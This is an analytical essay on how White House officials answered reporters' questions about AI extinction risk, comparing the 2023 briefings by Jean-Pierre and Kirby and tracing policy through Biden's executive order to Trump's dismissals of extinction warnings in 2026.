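Yudkowsky's interviewer had made nearly the same point to him the day before, and suggested saving the alarm for a more dangerous model, perhaps GPT-6. Yudkowsky answered that nobody was calling the existing systems dangerous. He thought it more likely than not that the world would survive GPT-5, but that by then companies would have built AI into everything, making it harder to stop. He did not trust himself or anyone else to pick the right moment. His reply explains why he would not wait, but it does less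 to address Tomasik's worry, since people who heard "everyone will die" from a television reporter are unlikely to remember that the warning was about a later system.

Weiss-Blatt had not changed her mind three years later. *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticised a documentary for treating the views of Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as though they deserved equal weight, and described Yudkowsky as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write Harry Potter fan fiction, but that has no bearing on whether he is right about AI. Shapira told Sirota that year that he was passing on a message from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and did not ask anyone to rely on Yudkowsky's credentials.

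## How the White House answered later questions

Reporters asked Jean-Pierre about AI again on 4 April 2023, five days after her exchange with Doocy. President Biden was due to discuss the technology's risks and opportunities that afternoon with his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. A reporter asked how soon the administration would introduce guidelines or a pause on more powerful systems. According to the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre replied that she had already had this question from "your colleague here, who was very dramatic about AI". She did not name Doocy but almost certainly meant him.

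She publicly recalled Doocy's manner but did not mention that he had quoted a prediction of extinction, and no reporter raised it. She said again that a comprehensive process was under way, gave no timeframe, and had nothing to announce about a moratorium. Later she called on a reporter named Peter, possibly Doocy, who asked about the criminal case against Donald Trump.

According to *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), Biden opened the meeting by joking that the unusually quiet reporters must think artificial intelligence was watching them, and people laughed. He then spoke of risks to society, the economy and national security, giving bias, disinformation and the loss of privacy as examples. He compared AI with social media, which he said had harmed young people's mental health.

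As Biden finished speaking, a reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen", Biden said. "It could be." That was more direct than anything Jean-Pierre had said on 30 March. But the reporter had not mentioned extinction, and Biden may have been thinking of the dangers he had just listed.

The meeting was probably not a response to Doocy or to the open letter, despite its timing. The council is a standing body whose meetings Biden recalled attending as Barack Obama's vice president, and five days is very little time to arrange for a president to meet outside scientists.

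On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An official briefed reporters by telephone the evening before, on condition of anonymity, and announced $140 million for seven research institutes and promised guidance on how federal agencies should use AI. Several companies had also agreed to let people at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, test their models in public.

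When a reporter on the call asked how AI could "go haywire", the official listed the main categories of risk: safety and security (from driverless cars to hacking), bias in housing and employment, surveillance, deepfakes that weaken trust in democracy, and lost jobs. The list did not include extinction, and no reporter asked about it. According to the White House transcript, the official planned to discuss risks in "current and near-term AI development" with the companies.

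The official said the government was starting there because work on today's harms would prepare it for "much more powerful technologies in the future". This was about the closest the administration's statements came to a reply to Yudkowsky that spring. Both the official's reasoning and Yudkowsky's argument depend on whether lessons from weak systems still apply to systems that could defeat humans. The official assumed that they do, and nobody on the call challenged that assumption.

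### The extinction statement and Kirby's answer

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of the three leading AI labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

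The signers did not say how large the risk was, how extinction might happen or what governments should do. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign beside someone who put it at 90%, and so could people who disagreed about a moratorium. The statement's brevity helped attract so many prominent signers, but it also let governments agree without committing to anything.

The next day John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, joined Jean-Pierre in the briefing room to announce $300 million in weapons for Ukraine and take questions on foreign policy. He spent about 40 minutes on subjects such as drone strikes on Moscow, a Chinese fighter that had flown too close to an American plane, and the persecution of Catholics in Nicaragua. Near the end a reporter asked about the extinction statement.

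The reporter asked whether the National Security Council took seriously a warning from experts that AI could lead to human extinction. The reporter got the centre's name slightly wrong and, in the White House transcript, spoke of "dozen experts", although hundreds of people had signed the warning.

Kirby said that the council, its head Jake Sullivan and the president had taken "both the promise and the challenges" of AI seriously since coming into office. He credited Biden with the meeting with the company chiefs, but the transcriber corrected this to the vice president. Three weeks later, Biden told an audience in San Francisco that "Kamala and I" had convened it (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Kirby also said that the president wanted government and industry to work together on the promise and the peril, and that "we're taking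 this extremely seriously."

The transcriber marked no laughter here, but did mark it when Kirby joked that reporters at the Pentagon greeted him less warmly and when a reporter joked about the endless coverage of the debt limit. This suggests that the reporters didn't laugh, though the transcriber could have missed a quiet chuckle. A blogger who reviews the week's AI news wrote that this time "no one laughed", and took hope from it.

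Kirby's wording is less encouraging. He never said "extinction", and because he had just spent several sentences on promise and peril, by "this" he could have meant the warning or AI in general. His claim that the administration had been serious since coming into office is easier to believe if he meant AI in general, because four weeks earlier an official had listed the main risks and left out extinction.

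Jean-Pierre had also told Doocy, "We are taking this very seriously." The mood in the room changed greatly between March and May, but she and Kirby gave similar answers. Both officials cited something the administration had already done, and neither said whether extinction was likely or what the government would do about it.

### What the two briefings can and cannot show

The circumstances differed in at least six ways.

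| | 30 March | 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | One author, whom Doocy called "an expert" | Hundreds of signers, including leading scientists and company heads |
| The warning as the reporter put it | Everyone will die without an indefinite pause | AI could lead to human extinction |
| The question | "Would you agree that does not sound good?" | Does the National Security Council take it seriously? |
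| Who answered | Jean-Pierre, who took questions on everything | Kirby, who spoke for the council |
| What the official could point to | The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an unfinished process | The meeting with company heads |
| The question just before | Baseball | Nicaragua and the war in Ukraine |

Any of these could explain why people laughed in March and not in May. Altman and Amodei had been guests of the White House four weeks before Kirby spoke, so laughing at a warning they had signed would have been awkward. It is also easier for an official to agree that the government should reduce a risk than to agree with Doocy's version, which would have meant saying from the podium that everyone was going to die.

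The way reporters asked may have mattered just as much. Doocy's deadpan understatement invited a joke, while the obvious answer to the May reporter's question was "yes". Kirby also had the easier job, because he was asked about his own organisation and nobody had just been laughing about baseball, as they had before Doocy's question.

These two cases cannot show whether people laughed because of Doocy's delivery or because the prediction came from one little-known researcher, since either cause alone would have produced laughter in March and none in May. A more useful comparison would change only one of these factors. For example, Doocy might have read the extinction statement to Jean-Pierre in the same voice, or another reporter might have put Yudkowsky's full sentence to her without irony.

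The March briefing comes a little closer to such a test, because the reporter, the official and the audience stayed the same throughout. People laughed at Doocy's joking question but, as far as the transcript shows, not at his more earnest ones. This suggests that the subject alone did not make them laugh, though the evidence is weak because they had only just finished laughing.

There is no good evidence that Doocy's question in March led to Kirby's answer on 31 May. The reporter had an obvious reason to ask about extinction that day, because the statement Kirby was responding to had come out the day before. The meeting Kirby cited had also taken place in May. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his departure made headlines around the world.

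Doocy's question may still have helped in ways that were not recorded. Press officers could have prepared better answers after it, or other reporters could have found the subject less embarrassing to raise. But Jean-Pierre's remark on 4 April shows only that she remembered Doocy as dramatic, and Kirby did not mention him. The advocates who thought in March that the range of respectable opinion was widening could reasonably cite the May briefing as evidence, though it would probably have been much the same if Doocy had asked about something else.

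Advocates who compared the March clip to *Don't Look Up* could also reply that a polite answer without a promise is only slightly better than a laugh. The government's later actions are a more useful test.

### Biden's order and its repeal

Doocy first asked in March whether the government would regulate AI. Biden gave a partial answer in October 2023, when he signed an AI executive order. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the order directed AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before releasing them. The order went well beyond the voluntary principles Jean-Pierre had cited but fell far short of the worldwide moratorium Yudkowsky wanted.

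Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, and three days later signed another that, according to Platformer, effectively ended the testing requirements. In February, Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." As a senator in March 2023, Vance had told Fox News it was too early to say what Congress should do.

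Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to capture the regulators. Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made a similar argument about motives in 2023. Whether or not the argument was sound, it gave the administration a reason to reject the warnings, which Jean-Pierre had lacked.

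In the spring of 2026, some officials began to reconsider. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was so good at finding ways to break into computers that the government considered it a national security risk. Platformer, citing the New York Times, reported in May that officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Trump then signed an executive order for voluntary evaluations and early access, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported.

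Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, took this as proof that safety fears had been "no mere hand-wringing". That conclusion is fair for hacking, but a government can worry a great deal about hackers without expecting AI to kill everyone. Nothing in Platformer's account suggests that officials had changed their minds about extinction.

### Trump on extinction

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the teams developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. On 10 September, as Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction.

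Trump dismissed concerns that AI could lead to human extinction, saying "No, I don't have any", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it lost the AI race, and he put its lead over China at about a year. Pentagon officials also dismissed the extinction warnings that week, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

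Trump had answered the question, which neither Jean-Pierre nor Kirby did. But he did not respond seriously, even though the reporter asked plainly and the people warning him were credible. They included staff of a leading lab, and Altman had told OpenAI employees that week that the company was considering slowing down. Trump's reply complicates explaining the contrast between March and May 2023 by the credibility of the warning and the plainness of the question alone, since how seriously officials respond evidently also depends a good deal on who is president.

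Trump became more scornful over the next few days. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy", as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he also attacked Amodei for wanting to slow development. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as the third time in three days that Trump had rejected calls for safety rules.

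Others in the government seem to have been less sure. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described an administration quietly split over whether to rein in AI. Trump gave no sign of doubt. On 21 September he mocked "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'" and insisted that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that American documents would call the technology "super intelligence" and promised to encourage it, Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

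Yudkowsky and others had long used "superintelligence" for the machine they feared. Trump used the word as praise, and also to change the subject. On 29 September he spoke to reporters after a lunch with technology executives including Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a reporter asks who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, and Trump replies, "It's not AI, it's SI". When another asks whether an accord the guests had signed is binding, he says, "I think it's morally binding". A third asks what a bad actor could do with the technology, and he talks about what a good actor could do for medicine.

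At least one reporter tried to press Trump on extinction. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*, described a press session that ended abruptly as a reporter began to challenge Trump's "hoax" remark. Bloomberg did not name the person who asked the question in Dallas, and Roll Call labels every reporter "Question", so it is unclear whether Doocy was among the questioners. On each of these occasions, Trump addressed the subject himself rather than leaving it to his press secretary.

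In October Trump said that anyone who used the term "artificial intelligence" was "the enemy", but his order on the new name binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*. The one hint of caution that month was a remark that AI must not become "too super", reported by the Russian state broadcaster RT in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026). RT gave the remark in Russian translation, and a single phrase from state media is thin evidence of a change of mind. By 18 November he was calling the technology "superior intelligence", according to The Steady State and Cash (2026), who asked in their critical essay *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* why he seemed to think that he alone should govern it.
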